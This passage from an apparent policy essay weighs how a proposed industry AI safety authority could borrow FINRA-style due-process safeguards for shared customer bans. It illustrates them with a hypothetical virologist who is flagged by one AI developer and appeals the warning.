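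At that point the companies had not settled the membership rules. They didn't expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, and some people in the industry feared a new barrier to entry, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He competes with them, but his concern about who writes the rules is reasonable.

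The authority's planned work covers testing, incident reports and auditor certification. None of this involves banned customers, so it is not a shared blocklist. The authority could still affect a shared blocklist by deciding who is qualified to audit threat-sharing, or by taking over the exchange later.

If the authority did move into exclusion, it would not gain FINRA's safeguards by copying FINRA's structure, because those safeguards come mostly from federal law. FINRA has to bring specific charges against a broker, hear the defence and keep a record. A broker who loses can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

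The law also protects outsiders like Harold Silver, whom the New York Stock Exchange cut off without giving reasons. Since 1975, a self-regulatory body that limits anyone's access to its members' services has had to state its grounds and offer a hearing, and the person can ask the SEC to review the decision. This rule would help the virologist, but it wouldn't bind an authority without government oversight. The companies would have to adopt something similar by contract, and even then, a panel that they created and could abolish would be weaker than the SEC.

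Another FINRA practice is worth borrowing. When a broker leaves, the brokerage files a notice giving the reason, which other firms can consult before hiring, and must send the broker a copy.

Who pays for oversight also matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares evaluators paid by the AI companies they assess to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the firms they rated. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, though critics worry that the public members can come to share the industry's view. The article recommends that AI companies fund shared testing tools but not the work of defining what counts as safe. Threat-sharing could be funded the same way, with developers paying for the database and a foundation or the government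 paying for the appeal panel.

### The virologist's case

Under a well-designed arrangement, Developer A would probably never share the virologist's name. She asked her questions openly, and A's reviewer couldn't tell what she intended, so A could close her account and share only the pattern of her questions. When she applied to B, its staff would know nothing about her. B might still refuse to answer the same questions, but it would be applying its own policy to everyone who asked them.

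Suppose instead that A breaks the rule on evidence and names her because the possible harm is so great. In the entry, A describes her questions and states that she used her real name and that the reviewer was undecided. She applies to B ten days after the ban. B puts her application on hold because of the warning, and within three days a biologist there reads the evidence and offers her a limited account. B also tells her that A sent a warning and explains how to challenge it.

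She appeals to A that week and encloses her university's biosafety approval. A takes the full 30 days and rejects the appeal, perhaps because approval letters are easy to forge. She goes to the outside panel, which calls the university, confirms that her project is real and withdraws the warning about a month later. B and every other recipient get the correction the next day. B's biologist reviews her account again and removes the extra limits, although B may still refuse some of her questions, as it would for any customer. A still doesn't want her as a customer, and under these rules it doesn't have to take her.

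The process takes around eleven weeks, and for most of that time she can use B for everything except the research that caused the trouble. The delay is a real burden on someone who did nothing wrong. A skilled attacker with a genuine university post might also pass, because the panel can confirm that a project exists but not what someone intends to do with it. B would therefore have to keep monitoring her use of the account, as it does with its other customers.
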